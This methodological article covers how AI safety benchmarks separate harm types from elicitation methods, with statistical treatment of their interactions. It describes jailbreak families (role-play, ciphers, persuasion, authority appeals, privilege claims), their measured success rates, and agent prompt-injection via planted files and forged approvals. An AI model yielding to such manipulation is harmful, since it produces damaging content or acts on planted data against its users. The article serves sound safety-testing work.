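# Separating the harm requested from the method of eliciting it in AI safety tests

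## How safety benchmarks are organised

A safety benchmark for a language model is a fixed set of requests and a rule for scoring the answers. Developers, buyers and regulators use these benchmarks to compare how often different models produce content that could hurt someone, such as instructions for a crime or abuse aimed at an ethnic group. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2025) counted 144 open datasets for measuring or improving language-model safety that appeared between June 2018 and December 2024, 59 of them in 2024. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of safety benchmarks, has 195 entries. Safety benchmarks share no standard set of categories. *A Taxonomy of Safety* (Rastegar, Hangya and colleagues, 2026) reports that some cover only a few kinds of harm, and others define or name the same harms differently.

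Benchmarks also differ in which parts of a harmful request they vary, which is harder to see from their category names. Any harmful request has a content (what the person wants) and a form (how the person asks for it). Some benchmarks vary only the content, while others vary both. If a benchmark doesn't vary the two separately, it is hard to tell which one affected the result.

### How a refusal test works

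A refusal test consists of requests that a model ought to decline. The tester sends a request, the model produces a response, and a scorer labels the response safe or unsafe. The scorer is usually a second language model with a written rubric, because people read tens of thousands of answers slowly and at great expense. Averaging the labels gives the unsafe-response rate:

unsafe-response rate = responses labelled unsafe ÷ all responses scored

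For example, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *SORRY-Bench*, put 440 requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It complied with 30% of them, or about 132.

Benchmarks use different rules to decide whether a response is unsafe. Xie and colleagues count a response as compliance if it contains substantial content that directly helps with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a lecture. A response that agrees to help but offers nothing useful counts as a refusal. *AIR-BENCH 2024* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives 0 for help, 0.5 for an ambiguous or evasive answer and 1 for a refusal, and its headline figure is the share of responses that score 1. An off-topic answer therefore counts as a refusal under the first rule but not under the second. A 30% compliance rate on one benchmark and a 70% refusal rate on another may describe quite different behaviour.

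### Harm types, elicitation methods and cells

A seed request is a harmful request in its plain form, such as "Write a five-star review of a restaurant I have never visited." A tester can send it as it stands, ask the model to play a character who writes such reviews for a living, or translate the sentence into French. All three versions request the same small fraud and differ only in approach.

Fraud is the harm type, the kind of harmful content or help requested. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics that builds several of these benchmarks, calls this a hazard. Plain asking, role-play and French are elicitation methods, or ways of putting a request to a model. Some elicitation methods are attacks, or jailbreaks, which people devise to get round a model's safeguards. Others, such as slang and misspelling, occur in ordinary writing.

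Each combination of a harm type and an elicitation method is a cell, such as fraud in French. If the tester adds harassment as a second harm type, with the seed request "Write a message mocking my classmate's accent", and uses the same three methods, there are six cells. A real benchmark needs many seed requests in each cell, since a single response is very little evidence of a rate.

### Three layouts

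The simplest layout is a list of harm categories, with every request in much the same form. SafetyFlowBench, the dataset from *SafetyFlow* (2025), has 23,446 short prompts under 7 dimensions of harm, which divide into 51 categories and 265 subcategories. DiagSafe, from *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), has a similar tree of 11, 34 and 84 categories, and also has a separate scoring rubric for each prompt. Such a benchmark gives a score for each harm, but it can classify content in great detail without giving any information about phrasing.

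A second layout lists "jailbreaks" as one more category beside the harms. Röttger and colleagues define the scope of their review this way, listing bias, toxicity, malicious instructions, harmful advice and finally "adversarial LLM usage", which includes jailbreaking. This is sensible for deciding which datasets belong in a review, but it makes scores hard to interpret because every jailbreak also requests some kind of harm. If a model had an unsafe-response rate of 5% for fraud, 5% for hate and 40% for jailbreaks, the 40% would come from requests for fraud, hate or other harms in unreported proportions. The model might be vulnerable to jailbreaks whatever the subject, or it might refuse those requesting hate but comply with those requesting fraud. Changing the mix of harms in the jailbreak category could also change the 40%, even if the model stayed the same.

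The third layout is a grid, or crossed design, which tests every harm type under every elicitation method. Each seed request appears in plain form and in every other form, so a tester can compare responses to two requests that differ only in elicitation method. A grid with ten methods needs ten times as many requests as seeds.

### What the benchmarks of 2024 varied

Researchers began building datasets around elicitation methods fairly late. Of the 25 datasets that Röttger and colleagues found from 2018 to 2021, 14 were about social bias in language models. Jailbreak datasets became a recognisable group only in August 2023, and Röttger and colleagues count 13 from then on. Researchers building benchmarks in 2024 therefore had to include attacks or justify leaving them out.

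*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does not include adversarial attacks. *SALAD-Bench* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds them to some of its prompts. SORRY-Bench and AIR-Bench both rephrase every request, but in different ways.

| Benchmark | Harm categories tested | Seed material | Ways of asking | Which seeds received them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
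| MLCommons v0.5 (Vidgen and colleagues) | 7 | 725 sentence fragments | 13 interaction types, none of them attacks | All, with 11 types for activities and 2 for viewpoints |
| SALAD-Bench (Li and colleagues) | 66 | about 21,000 questions | several families of attack | about 4,000 |
| SORRY-Bench (Xie and colleagues) | 44 | 440 requests | 20 changes of phrasing | All |
| AIR-Bench (Zeng and colleagues) | 314 | 1,873 prompts | uncommon dialect, appeal to authority | All |

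The first MLCommons benchmark is closer to a grid of hazards and interaction types than its published grades show. Experts wrote short fragments, which the team combined with 32 templates to produce 43,090 prompts. The templates follow interaction types drawn from speech act theory in linguistics. A user might ask how to run an online scam, ask what will happen if they run one, or mention that they once tried. The same types recur across all seven hazards. The team deliberately left out jailbreaks because it had in mind typical, malicious and vulnerable users who know little about how models work.

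LlamaGuard, an open safety filter, then labelled the responses. Each model received one of five grades for each hazard, based on its percentage of unsafe responses, and its overall grade was the worst of these. Grading by hazard was useful because a single pooled rate would mostly have measured hate. Hate accounted for 27,250 of the prompts, about 63%, because the templates inserted the names of many protected groups. The dataset also classifies prompts by interaction type, but these types have no grades of their own.

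Li and colleagues wanted harder questions because they observed that modern models already handled traditional harmful questions safely about 99% of the time. They put their base questions to a panel of models and kept about 4,000 that the models did not commonly reject. They then applied human-written jailbreaks, attacks generated by other language models, and text strings found by computer search to these questions, which produced about 240,000 candidates. They ran all the candidates on the models and kept the 5,000 that drew the most unsafe responses.

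Gemini Pro was safe on 88% of the base questions and on 20% of the attack set, while Claude 2 went from 99.8% to 88%. Neither drop measures the effect of the attacks alone, because the attack set contains questions that models were already inclined to answer, in versions that had already worked. GPT-4 was weakest on "Representation & Toxicity Harms" in the base set and on "Human Autonomy & Integrity Harms" in the attack set. The attacks may have changed which harms were hardest for it, but the filtering could have produced the same change if it kept easier questions from some domains than from others.

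SORRY-Bench avoids this problem. Xie and colleagues wrote 10 requests for each of 44 harm types, all phrased as instructions. They then altered each request in 20 ways, using six writing styles, five persuasion techniques, four encodings or ciphers, and five languages other than English. They added all 8,800 altered requests without selecting them by outcome.

Changes of phrasing had large effects, some raising compliance and others lowering it. An appeal to authority raised GPT-4o's compliance rate from 30% to 91%. The encodings lowered compliance for most models, mainly because the models could not understand the request and produced nonsense, which counts as refusal. GPT-4o, which was better at reading the encodings, complied more often under two of the four. A chart gives the compliance of 56 models for each harm type, with the requests in plain form. A table gives the effect of each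 change of phrasing on eight models, averaged over all the harm types. The requests cover every combination of harm type and phrasing, but neither display shows how the effect of a phrasing varies by harm type.

Zeng and colleagues took their 314 risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies, because earlier benchmarks had missed many of the risks listed in these documents. They rewrote their base prompts in an uncommon dialect and again with an appeal to authority, which gave 5,694 prompts in all. The main results are refusal rates for each risk category, with the three versions combined. Every category has roughly the same mix of versions, so comparisons between categories are fair, but models that behave very differently can get the same score. A model that refuses 60% of the prompts in each version gets the same score as one that refuses 90% of the plain and dialect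 versions and none of the prompts that cite an authority.

### What has followed

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a much larger grid for *S-Eval*. They criticised earlier benchmarks for including jailbreaks "without mapping to original prompts", which leaves a tester with no plain version to compare. They generated 20,000 base prompts across 102 risks, half in English and half in Chinese, and applied ten attacks to each, giving 200,000 attack prompts. For *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, other researchers grouped S-Eval's prompts by risk category and language and drew 1% at random from each group. They did not group them by attack type, so chance decided how the ten attacks were spread across the risks, and sampling this way can easily unbalance a grid.

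MLCommons moved towards the grid in stages. Its AILuminate safety benchmark covers 12 hazards with more than 24,000 prompts per language, and tests behaviour without deliberate attacks. A separate jailbreak benchmark, also numbered v0.5, then took safety prompts, sent them once as they stood and once under attack, and scored both sets of responses in the same way. The difference between the two is the resilience gap:

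resilience gap = unsafe-response rate under attack − unsafe-response rate for the same seed requests in plain form

Version 0.7 classified attacks by how they work but did not add a new test. In October 2026, Maple, Yucel and colleagues combined hazards and attacks in one test in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. They used 24 seed requests for each of 11 hazards, and 12 attacks, one of which they dropped from the analysis because of a problem with the scorer. They treat hazard and attack as "complementary and orthogonal" dimensions because one attack can target every hazard and many attacks can target the same hazard. The share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% without attacks to about 19% with them. The team reports results by system, hazard and attack family.

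In *MMJailBench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to models that take images as well as text. They object that existing benchmarks pair one prompt with one image, so an attack's success could be due to the wording, the image or the subject. Their benchmark includes every combination of 272 harmful requests, 6 framings, 5 kinds of accompanying image and 2 ways of delivering the instruction (typed, or as text inside an image). They tested 16 models on all 16,320 combinations.

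Plain lists of harms are still in use. SafetyFlow and DiagSafe, which both use them, are newer than the grids of 2024. MLCommons also still offers its safety and jailbreak tests as separate members of one family, as its page *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* explains. One obvious reason to keep things simple is that a developer who knows which harms and which ways of asking a model handles badly may feel there is little left to learn.

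Whether a safety test needs to run every combination of harm and method, or can rely on separate averages for each, depends on how much a method's effect varies between harms. In SORRY-Bench, harassment was among the harms the models refused most often, and appeals to authority made GPT-4o far more compliant on average. If those appeals work about equally well on every harm, the two averages are enough for a decent guess at how GPT-4o responds to a request for harassment that cites an authority, and running every combination wastes money. If the appeals work on tax fraud but fail on harassment, the guess will be wrong, and only testing harassment with an appeal to authority can reveal the error.

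## Where the harm ends and the method begins

Separate averages for a harm, such as harassment, and a method, such as an appeal to authority, make sense only if a tester can vary one without changing the other. This is usually easy. For example, putting a request for a fake review in capital letters doesn't change the harm requested. Some features of a request are harder to classify as harm or method. A user who claims to be a nurse may be one, or may be lying to get past a safeguard. With copyright infringement, the harm is hard to separate from the task because it consists of printing a particular text.

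The most careful definitions are in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark. The paper defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, identified by a class of content or an outcome, such as a privacy violation. An attack is a strategy for inducing the hazardous behaviour, such as encoding the request or giving the model a persona. The October benchmark's phrase "complementary and orthogonal" comes from this paper.

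Version 0.5 grouped its attacks under loose descriptive labels, so its users had trouble telling which kinds of attack a model resisted, or whether a failure on one hazard would recur on others under a similar attack. The team separated hazards from attacks for this reason.

### How MLCommons classifies attacks

Maple and colleagues classify attacks by mechanism, meaning the way a prompt manipulates the model. Classifying by result would put an attack that hides a request in a cipher and one that misspells it under the same heading, such as "policy evasion", and nobody could tell which defence had failed. They divide attacks into four families, then eight categories, then seventeen narrow classes called leaves.

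| Family | What the attacker changes | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Spelling or wording, while keeping the meaning | Edits made for one prompt; edits designed for reuse |
| Encoding Abuse | How the text is represented or laid out | Encodings and Unicode tricks; wrappers and schemas |
| Overt Carriers | The rules or role the model is openly told to adopt | Direct overrides; role-play and templates |
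| Composition & Ordering | How the parts of the prompt fit together | Misleading framing; assembly from fragments |

To build the tree, the team searched four research databases and several public lists for attacks that appeared between 2015 and 2025. They drafted the branches, placed the attacks on them, and revised the branches wherever an attack fitted two places or none. They stopped when every attack had exactly one leaf and another round changed nothing. Every split in the tree has a single written criterion.

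Each prompt in a benchmark also belongs to exactly one leaf, so the counts for the leaves add up to the total, and two people who label the same prompt should reach the same answer. A leaf is a class of prompts rather than a single wording. MLCommons (2026) notes in its announcement of the classification that one mechanism can take many surface forms, so a benchmark needs several variants of each. Two benchmarks could cover the same leaf and get different results because they chose different variants.

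The tree covers only attacks that fit in one message. It leaves out long conversations, attacks across languages, and instructions planted in documents the model retrieves.

### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

Calling harm and method orthogonal can mean that their labels are independent or that their effects are. The first does not imply the second.

Testers can fairly easily label a prompt's hazard and attack independently, taking the hazard label from the seed request and the attack label from what they did to that seed. Maple and colleagues keep the hazard label when they transform a prompt, so neither label restricts the other.

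If the effects were independent, an attack would raise the unsafe-response rate by the same amount for every hazard. A system of labels can't establish this, because it is a claim about how models behave. Similarly, a doctor can give any drug to any patient, but that doesn't mean every drug works equally well on everyone.

The October benchmark labels hazards and attacks separately, but the effect of the attacks varied with the hazard. Maple and colleagues found that attacks raised the unsafe-response rate for violent crimes from 1.56% to 16.67%, but lowered it for sexual content from 20.31% to 17.67%. They call hazards and attacks orthogonal, but also observe that "attack effectiveness varies by hazard". The two statements are compatible if "orthogonal" describes only the labels.

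Even when harm and method are labeled independently, some combinations aren't worth testing. The October benchmark omits one hazard that the MLCommons safety benchmark covers, Specialized Advice. The scoring standard allows a full answer to a medical, legal, financial or electoral question as long as the model adds that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. The disclaimer is for users who might trust the answer too much. The team saw little use in testing whether a jailbreak could remove it, because anyone who goes to the trouble of a jailbreak is already ignoring disclaimers.

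### Copyright in HarmBench

HarmBench, a widely used benchmark from 2024, has two classifications of the same requests. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) give the counts for the 398 items they analysed. The functional classification describes the kind of request:

- 199 standard items, which ask directly
- 99 contextual items, which put the request in a longer scenario
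- 100 copyright items, which ask the model to reproduce protected text

The semantic classification sorts items by subject into seven categories: copyright (100 items), cybercrime (67), misinformation (65), illegal activities (63), chemical or biological harm (56), harassment (25) and general harm (22).

Most subjects in HarmBench have both standard and contextual items, so a tester can compare the two forms within a subject such as cybercrime. All 100 copyright items, however, are labelled "copyright" for both subject and form, so if a model does badly on them, HarmBench has no comparison to show which of the two was responsible.

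The overlap also makes it hard to judge which classification matters more. Stewart and colleagues fitted one statistical model that grouped the items by the three functional categories and another that grouped them by the seven subjects. They then used each to predict held-out responses from a pool of 81 language models. The prediction errors were almost equal, with log-losses of 0.258 and 0.255. This is only weak evidence that the form of a request matters about as much as its subject, because a quarter of the items form the same group in both statistical models.

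Copyright is a type of harm, and it doesn't have to overlap with the method of asking. A tester can request the lyrics of a protected song plainly, within a scenario or in code. MLCommons treats intellectual property as an ordinary hazard and applies attacks to it. In HarmBench's list of functional categories, copyright describes the task of reproducing a text rather than a way of asking for it. Adding contextual copyright requests to HarmBench would let testers compare them with plain ones.

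### Prompts that use several methods at once

The rule of one leaf per prompt works well for attacks that researchers build to test one mechanism, but less well for what people type when they are trying to get an answer.

Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025), in *Guarding the Guardrails*, gave 48 master's students two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The students produced 1,364 conversations, 185 of them successful. The team labelled the techniques in each conversation, using seven families:

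- impersonation and fiction
- claims of special privileges
- persuasion
- overloading the model's attention
- encoding and obfuscation
- conflicting goals
- gradual corruption of the conversation

Most conversations needed more than one label. Role-play appeared 331 times as part of a combination.

The success rate of any one family is hard to interpret because a conversation that used three families counts in three rows of the team's table. The rows, which include one for automatic attacks and one for conversations with no technique, add up to 2,457 conversations and 330 successes, but these totals count some conversations more than once. Impersonation has a success rate of 15.1%, though some of those successes may be due more to another technique in the same conversation. The overlap comes partly from the length of the conversations, which had about three adversarial prompts each. Single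 messages might need fewer labels.

Maple and colleagues classify a mixed prompt by its dominant mechanism and leave out prompts with no clearly dominant one until a future version. This keeps the categories from overlapping, but it excludes some of the most common behaviour in the Italian exercise. Choosing a dominant mechanism also involves guessing which part of the prompt elicits the harmful response, which is what the test is supposed to find out.

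The alternative is to record each method as present or absent. Role-play in French is then a combination of two methods, and a tester can compare it with role-play in English and with a plain request in French. This splits method into several dimensions, as MMJailBench does with framing, accompanying image and delivery. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by target as well as technique. Maple and colleagues considered several independent dimensions but chose a single tree because it makes labelling simpler. That is reasonable for a first benchmark, but the combinations it leaves out will matter more as attackers combine more methods.

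### How someone found the prompt

People and computer programs can both search for prompts that work. The search is different from the prompt it produces, though researchers often call both "the attack".

Giarrusso and colleagues keep them apart. Their students had no time to run automated searches, but they could try text strings that programs had found in earlier research. The team labelled these "Automatic Attacks" and described the label as orthogonal to the seven families. The strings succeeded in 12 of 51 conversations (23.5%), the highest rate in the table, but this rate doesn't show how they worked.

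Maple and colleagues write that a prompt's place in the MLCommons tree should depend solely on its observable properties, yet they divide the Perturbation family by how the edits were made and used. One category holds edits that a person makes by hand for one prompt. The other holds edits that come from automated rewriting or sustained trial and error, for use on many prompts. If a person and a program produced the same paraphrase, the two copies would belong in different categories, but an annotator who had only the text could not tell them apart.

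Suppose a program searches for a separate prompt for each seed request and keeps trying until one works. The "same method" applied to fraud and to hate is then two different prompts, each kept because it worked. If fraud has the higher unsafe-response rate, the program may have made more attempts at it. A benchmark should therefore record how many attempts a search made and on which models.

The October benchmark handles part of this problem well. Maple and colleagues chose the settings for each attack by testing about 15 development requests, generally one from each hazard, on three models and keeping the settings with the highest success rates. They excluded the development requests from the final results. The attacks are therefore stronger than average versions would be, but the team did not tune them to one hazard at the expense of the others.

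### Agents that nobody asked to do harm

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as email or a payment system. In a chat test, the harmful request usually comes from the user, but an agent's user may want something innocent while someone else plants a false document for the agent to read. There may therefore be no harmful seed request.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *WeClawArena*, tested agents that work for different people and have to cooperate, for example to agree a sale or book a trip. They distinguish the harm surface, which is the type of final failure, from the delivery surface, which is the route by which the attack reaches the agents. There are four harm surfaces:

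- collaboration, such as a deal that the attack causes to collapse
- security, such as reliance on false evidence
- privacy, such as the disclosure of a secret budget
- governance, such as action without valid approval

Delivery surfaces include messages from other agents, files, database rows and approval records. In one run, a buyer's agent took a false price from an untrusted source and completed the purchase at that price. The harm surface was security, and the delivery surface was the planted information.

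The planted material must not create the harmful result by itself. An attack counts as successful only if the agents act on the material and a judge model finds a clear link between the attack and the final harm. This separates the delivery of the attack from its outcome, much as a chat benchmark separates a harmful request from a harmful answer.

The benchmark has 124 base tasks, each with one harmless version and four attacked versions, one for each harm surface. Wang and colleagues call these four versions "attack vectors", although their names describe harms. Across the eight models tested, governance attacks succeeded in 400 of 939 judged runs (43%) and collaboration attacks in 170 of 939 (18%).

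The differences between those rates could come from the harm or from its delivery, because the team recorded the delivery surface of each attack but did not test every harm surface with every delivery surface. Governance attacks may succeed more often because agents are careless about approvals, or because the forged records that carry them are more convincing than messages. Holding the innocent task fixed doesn't separate these explanations, because the harm and its delivery can still change together. A tester would have to hold the harmful outcome fixed too, for instance by trying to extract the same secret budget once through a message and once through a file.

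### A test for doubtful cases

For chat models, a tester can settle most doubtful cases by holding the seed request fixed and asking whether the harm of a full answer has changed. A full answer is what a completely obedient and capable model would write. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write the seed request in plain form and describe a full answer to it.
2. Change the request and describe a full answer to the new version, translating or decoding it if necessary.
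3. Compare what a person could do with the two answers, and whom each could hurt.

If the harm is the same, the change is an elicitation method. If it differs, the tester has written a new seed request, which needs its own plain version for comparison. The tester can decide this without running a model. Whether a real model refuses or misunderstands the request should not affect the label, because that is what the benchmark will measure later.

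In the seed request "Write a five-star review of a restaurant I have never visited," replacing "five-star review" with "glowing write-up" does not change the harm requested. "How do restaurants spot fake reviews?" is a different request, and its answer is mostly useful. If an automatic rewriter produced this question and the model answered it, a careless benchmark could record a successful attempt to elicit help with fraud. Maple and colleagues require perturbations to preserve meaning, but their examples include euphemism, which can easily soften the request along with its wording.

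In October the team replaced invalid or incomplete transformations with valid prompts from a different attack in the same category. This preserves the harm label, but different seeds in a category may end up with different attacks.

**Specificity** is part of the harm requested. "Tell me about fake reviews" and "Write a fake review of this restaurant and praise the lamb" are both about fraud, but only the second asks for something ready to post. The MLCommons scoring standard has a scale for this kind of difference, called Enablement, which gives 1 point for background or common knowledge and 2 for specific, usable help. A benchmark with detailed fraud requests and vague hate requests could make a model look weaker on fraud just because of how the team wrote the requests.

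**Fiction** can reduce some harms but not others. If a character in a story explains a working procedure, the reader still learns it, and the harm is much the same as without the story. Defamation is different because an openly invented story about a real person may not persuade anyone. Maple and colleagues list defamation among five hazards in which the harmful output is the content itself, and their example is a "credibly framed" false claim. For child sexual exploitation, their standard makes no exception for narrative. Testers therefore have to check each combination of harm and method, since a check on role-play in general would miss these differences.

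Whether a **claimed identity** is part of the method or the harm depends on the claim. Giarrusso and colleagues classify false appeals to authority as persuasion and claims of administrator status as privilege escalation. Both are methods, because dangerous instructions are the same whoever the user claims to be. A true claim might make the answer appropriate, but the model usually can't check it, and a benchmark can score the response without deciding who sent the request. If a user asking for a strict diet says they are fourteen, however, the claim belongs in the seed request because it changes the harm, since the same diet is more dangerous for that user than for most adults.

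**Language** is usually a method by this test, because a faithful translation of an answer is about as useful as the original. Researchers still classify it differently. SORRY-Bench counts translation among its changes of phrasing, while S-Eval writes base prompts in two languages and then applies attacks to both sets. Giarrusso and colleagues put languages with little training data under encoding and obfuscation, though their students mostly wrote in Italian simply because the model was built for it. Version 0.7 of the MLCommons work excludes attacks across languages but lists translation among the strategies a good classification should cover. S-Eval's approach seems best, because writing in one's own language isn't an attack, and recording language separately lets a tester study role-play in Italian without having to classify it as only one or the other.

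Translation can change the harm when the content is aimed at particular readers. A slur may have no equivalent in another language, or only a much milder one, and a translator who picks the milder word changes the seed request.

**Modality**, meaning whether a request arrives as text, an image or something else, can belong to the method or to the harm, depending on what the image contributes. A picture of typed words is part of the method if the user could have typed the same words in the message. If a user uploads a photograph of a classmate and asks for an insulting caption, the photograph is part of the harm because it identifies the victim, and a text-only version is the same request only if it describes that person.

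## Main effects, interactions and confounding

Finding out whether harm and method have separate effects requires data and some statistics. The statistics come from the design of experiments, where harm type and elicitation method are two factors. The values of a factor are its levels, so fraud and harassment are levels of harm type.

### Two harms, two ways of asking

Suppose a tester has seed requests for two harms, A and B, and sends every request both plainly and under role-play. The unsafe-response rates, invented for this example, are:

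| | Plain | Role-play | Average | Change under role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 2% | 30% | 16% | +28 points |
| Harm B | 15% | 18% | 16.5% | +3 points |
| Average | 8.5% | 24% | 16.25% | +15.5 points |

The main effect of role-play is its average effect on the two harms, 15.5 points. The main effect of harm type is the difference between the two row averages, half a point. Both figures are correct, but they describe the model badly because role-play multiplies the rate for A by fifteen and hardly changes the rate for B. The model does 13 points worse on B than on A when the user asks plainly, and 12 points worse on A than on B under role-play, so the two harms look about equally risky on average.

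NIST's *Process Improvement*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an interaction as a case where one factor's effect depends on the level of another. Here its size is the difference between the two changes:

interaction = (30 − 2) − (18 − 15) = 25 percentage points

This is also the difference between the two resilience gaps. If it were zero, the averages would be enough to reconstruct every cell.

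Suppose a second tester examines the same model with a flat category list of "A", "B" and "jailbreaks", and happens to make all the jailbreaks by putting B requests into role-play. The scores are 2%, 15% and 18%. The model's true rate for A requests in role-play is 30%, but this test doesn't measure it. A reader would naturally conclude from the scores that A is the model's strong point and that jailbreaks make little difference. Even a reader who found out that the jailbreaks came from B would estimate that role-play adds 3 points and guess 5% for A in role-play. A different model whose true rate was 5% would get the same three scores, and adding more requests to the three categories would not distinguish the two models.

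Effects in opposite directions can make an average even less informative. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, a 2026 study of moral judgements, the language of a story had almost no average effect on whether models blamed the person in it, because some models were more lenient when the story was in Chinese and others were harsher.

### Crossed, nested and confounded designs

The first tester's design is crossed. In a nested design, each harm has its own set of methods. In a confounded design, harm and method change together.

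| Design | Example | What the tester can estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed | Fraud and hate, each under role-play and in a cipher | Both main effects and the interaction |
| Nested | Fraud under role-play and flattery; hate in a cipher and in slang | Differences between methods within each harm, and each harm's average under its own methods |
| Confounded | Fraud under role-play; hate in a cipher | One difference, which mixes harm and method |

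Penn State's *Nested Treatment Design*, a page of course notes, explains nesting with a study of how much students exercise in two cities in each of three US regions. The study can compare the two cities in the Northeast, or the averages of the regions. It can't estimate the effect of being "city 1", because city 1 in the Northeast is a different place from city 1 in the Midwest. According to the notes, a nested factor has no interaction with the factor it is nested in.

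A nested safety test tries each method on only one type of harm, but this is a choice made in designing the test. The same methods could be used with other harms. Anyone can put a fraud request into a cipher, for example. The interaction between harm and method is therefore a real feature of the model's behaviour, even though a nested test can't measure it separately. The differences between methods that a nested test does measure combine the main effect with the interaction. If role-play beats flattery by 20 points on fraud, role-play might be the stronger method in general, or it might just suit fraud.

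Adding the plain version of every seed improves a nested test considerably. The tester can then compare harms in plain form and measure what each attack adds for the harm it is paired with. The test still doesn't show which attack is stronger, because no two attacks were tried on the same harm.

Confounding can also be partial. Suppose a benchmark includes all four cells of the invented example, but 90% of its A requests are plain and 90% of its B requests use role-play. The pooled rates are then 4.8% for A and 17.7% for B, although the two harms have almost the same average in a balanced grid. Using the same number of requests in every cell prevents this, as does averaging the cell rates instead of the raw responses.

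In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025), the attack strategy may be confounded with the request. For the study, 26 people wrote 363 harmful scenarios, each with one harm category and, with a few exceptions, one attack strategy. Each scenario has a text-only version and a version with an image, both using the same strategy, so the comparison between text and images is well controlled. The comparison between strategies is weaker because it uses different scenarios and the writers chose their own strategies. If they tended to choose role-play for requests that suited it, role-play would look more effective than it is.

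NIST states that full factorial designs, which include every combination of factor levels, have no confounding. This applies only to the factors in the design. For example, if the fraud seeds are more specific than the hate seeds, crossing harms with elicitation methods can't correct for that difference.

### The model as an equation

For a test with yes-or-no outcomes, statisticians usually work with odds. If p is the probability of an unsafe response, the odds are p ÷ (1 − p), and the logit, or log-odds, is the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The four rates in the example, 2%, 15%, 18% and 30%, become log-odds of −3.89, −1.73, −1.52 and −0.85.

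Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, recommend models of this type for AI evaluations. For a grid of harms and methods, the equation is:

logit(p) = mean + harm effect + method effect + harm-by-method effect + seed effect

- The **mean** is the average log-odds over all the cells, which is −2.00 here, or about 12%.
- The **harm effect** is how far a harm lies above or below the mean, averaged over methods. It is −0.37 for A and +0.37 for B.
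- The **method effect** is the same thing for a method, averaged over harms: +0.82 for role-play and −0.82 for plain asking.
- The **harm-by-method effect** is whatever remains in a cell after the first three terms. For A under role-play it is +0.71.
- The **seed effect** is how much more or less likely one particular request is to succeed than a typical request for the same harm. For a typical seed it is zero.

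For a typical A request under role-play, the terms add up to −2.00 − 0.37 + 0.82 + 0.71 = −0.84, which converts back to 30%. Without the harm-by-method effect, the sum is −1.55, or 17.5%. This is the best estimate from the separate averages alone, and it is 12.5 points too low.

A grid of 11 hazards and 12 methods, counting plain asking as a method, has 10 × 11 = 110 harm-by-method effects that can vary independently. If each estimate rests on a couple of dozen seeds, some will look large by chance. Luettgau and colleagues deal with this kind of problem by partial pooling, which pulls uncertain estimates towards the average of similar ones. *DEPART*, a 2026 study of multilingual models, uses partial pooling for its hundreds of pairwise interactions because separate estimates would be unstable. In safety testing, however, if one cell really is much worse than the others, pooling will make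 it look milder until there is enough data to show otherwise.

### Percentage points or log-odds

The size of an interaction depends on the scale used to measure it, and the scale can also determine whether there is an interaction at all. Suppose an attack multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by five for every harm. The rate of unsafe responses would rise from 2% to about 9% for one harm, and from 30% to about 68% for another. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale, because the log-odds rise by the same amount for both harms. There is a large interaction in percentage points, because the first rate rises by 7 points and the second by 38.

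An attack and a harm can also interact in odds without interacting in percentage points. If an attack adds 10 percentage points to the rate for every harm, it takes one from 2% to 12% and another from 40% to 50%. The odds rise nearly sevenfold for the first harm but by only half for the second.

*Discourse on measurement*, a 2025 paper on psychological measurement, uses memory to illustrate how the choice of measure can produce an interaction. Two influences may add up in their effect on the strength of a memory but interact in their effect on recall rates, because the curve that relates strength to the chance of recall is not a straight line. A language model may have something like a tendency to comply, related to its compliance rate by a similar curve. A moderate push toward complying will then change few answers if the model refuses a request almost every time, but can change many if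 it was close to evenly split.

Some interactions remain under any change of scale that keeps the rates in order. In the two-harm example, role-play raises the rate from 2% to 30% for A and from 15% to 18% for B. B's rise lies inside A's, so A has the larger rise on any such scale. On the log-odds scale, for instance, role-play multiplies the odds by 21 for A and by 1.24 for B. The 2026 genetics paper *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes another case, in which a factor raises an outcome in one setting and lowers it in another. The October MLCommons rates fit this pattern, since attacks raised the rate for violent crimes and lowered it for sexual content, though sampling error could account for a small fall.

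*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a 2022 medical guide, states that if two factors both cause an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on the scale of rate differences, rate ratios, or both. Harm type and elicitation method usually both affect the outcome, so saying that they interact is not very informative without the scale and size of the interaction.

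Percentage points are the right scale for estimating how much harmful output a model will produce. If users send 10,000 requests for each harm in the example, using role-play instead of asking plainly adds 2,800 unsafe responses for A and 300 for B. Epidemiologists also have to choose a scale, and according to *Annual Research Review*, a paper on developmental disorders, they generally agree on using differences in rates for public-health purposes.

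Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of an attack across harms or models that start from very different rates. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point, but it is a roughly tenfold increase in the odds, and a developer would want to know why a safeguard had become so much weaker. Log-odds also suit prediction, because adding effects on this scale can never produce a rate below 0% or above 100%. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a 2007 reporting guideline, warns that neither additive nor multiplicative models point to a particular biological mechanism. Similarly, log-odds don't reveal how a language model's safeguard works. A sensible policy is to fit the statistical model in log-odds and publish the rate in every cell, so that readers can compute both additive and multiplicative interactions.

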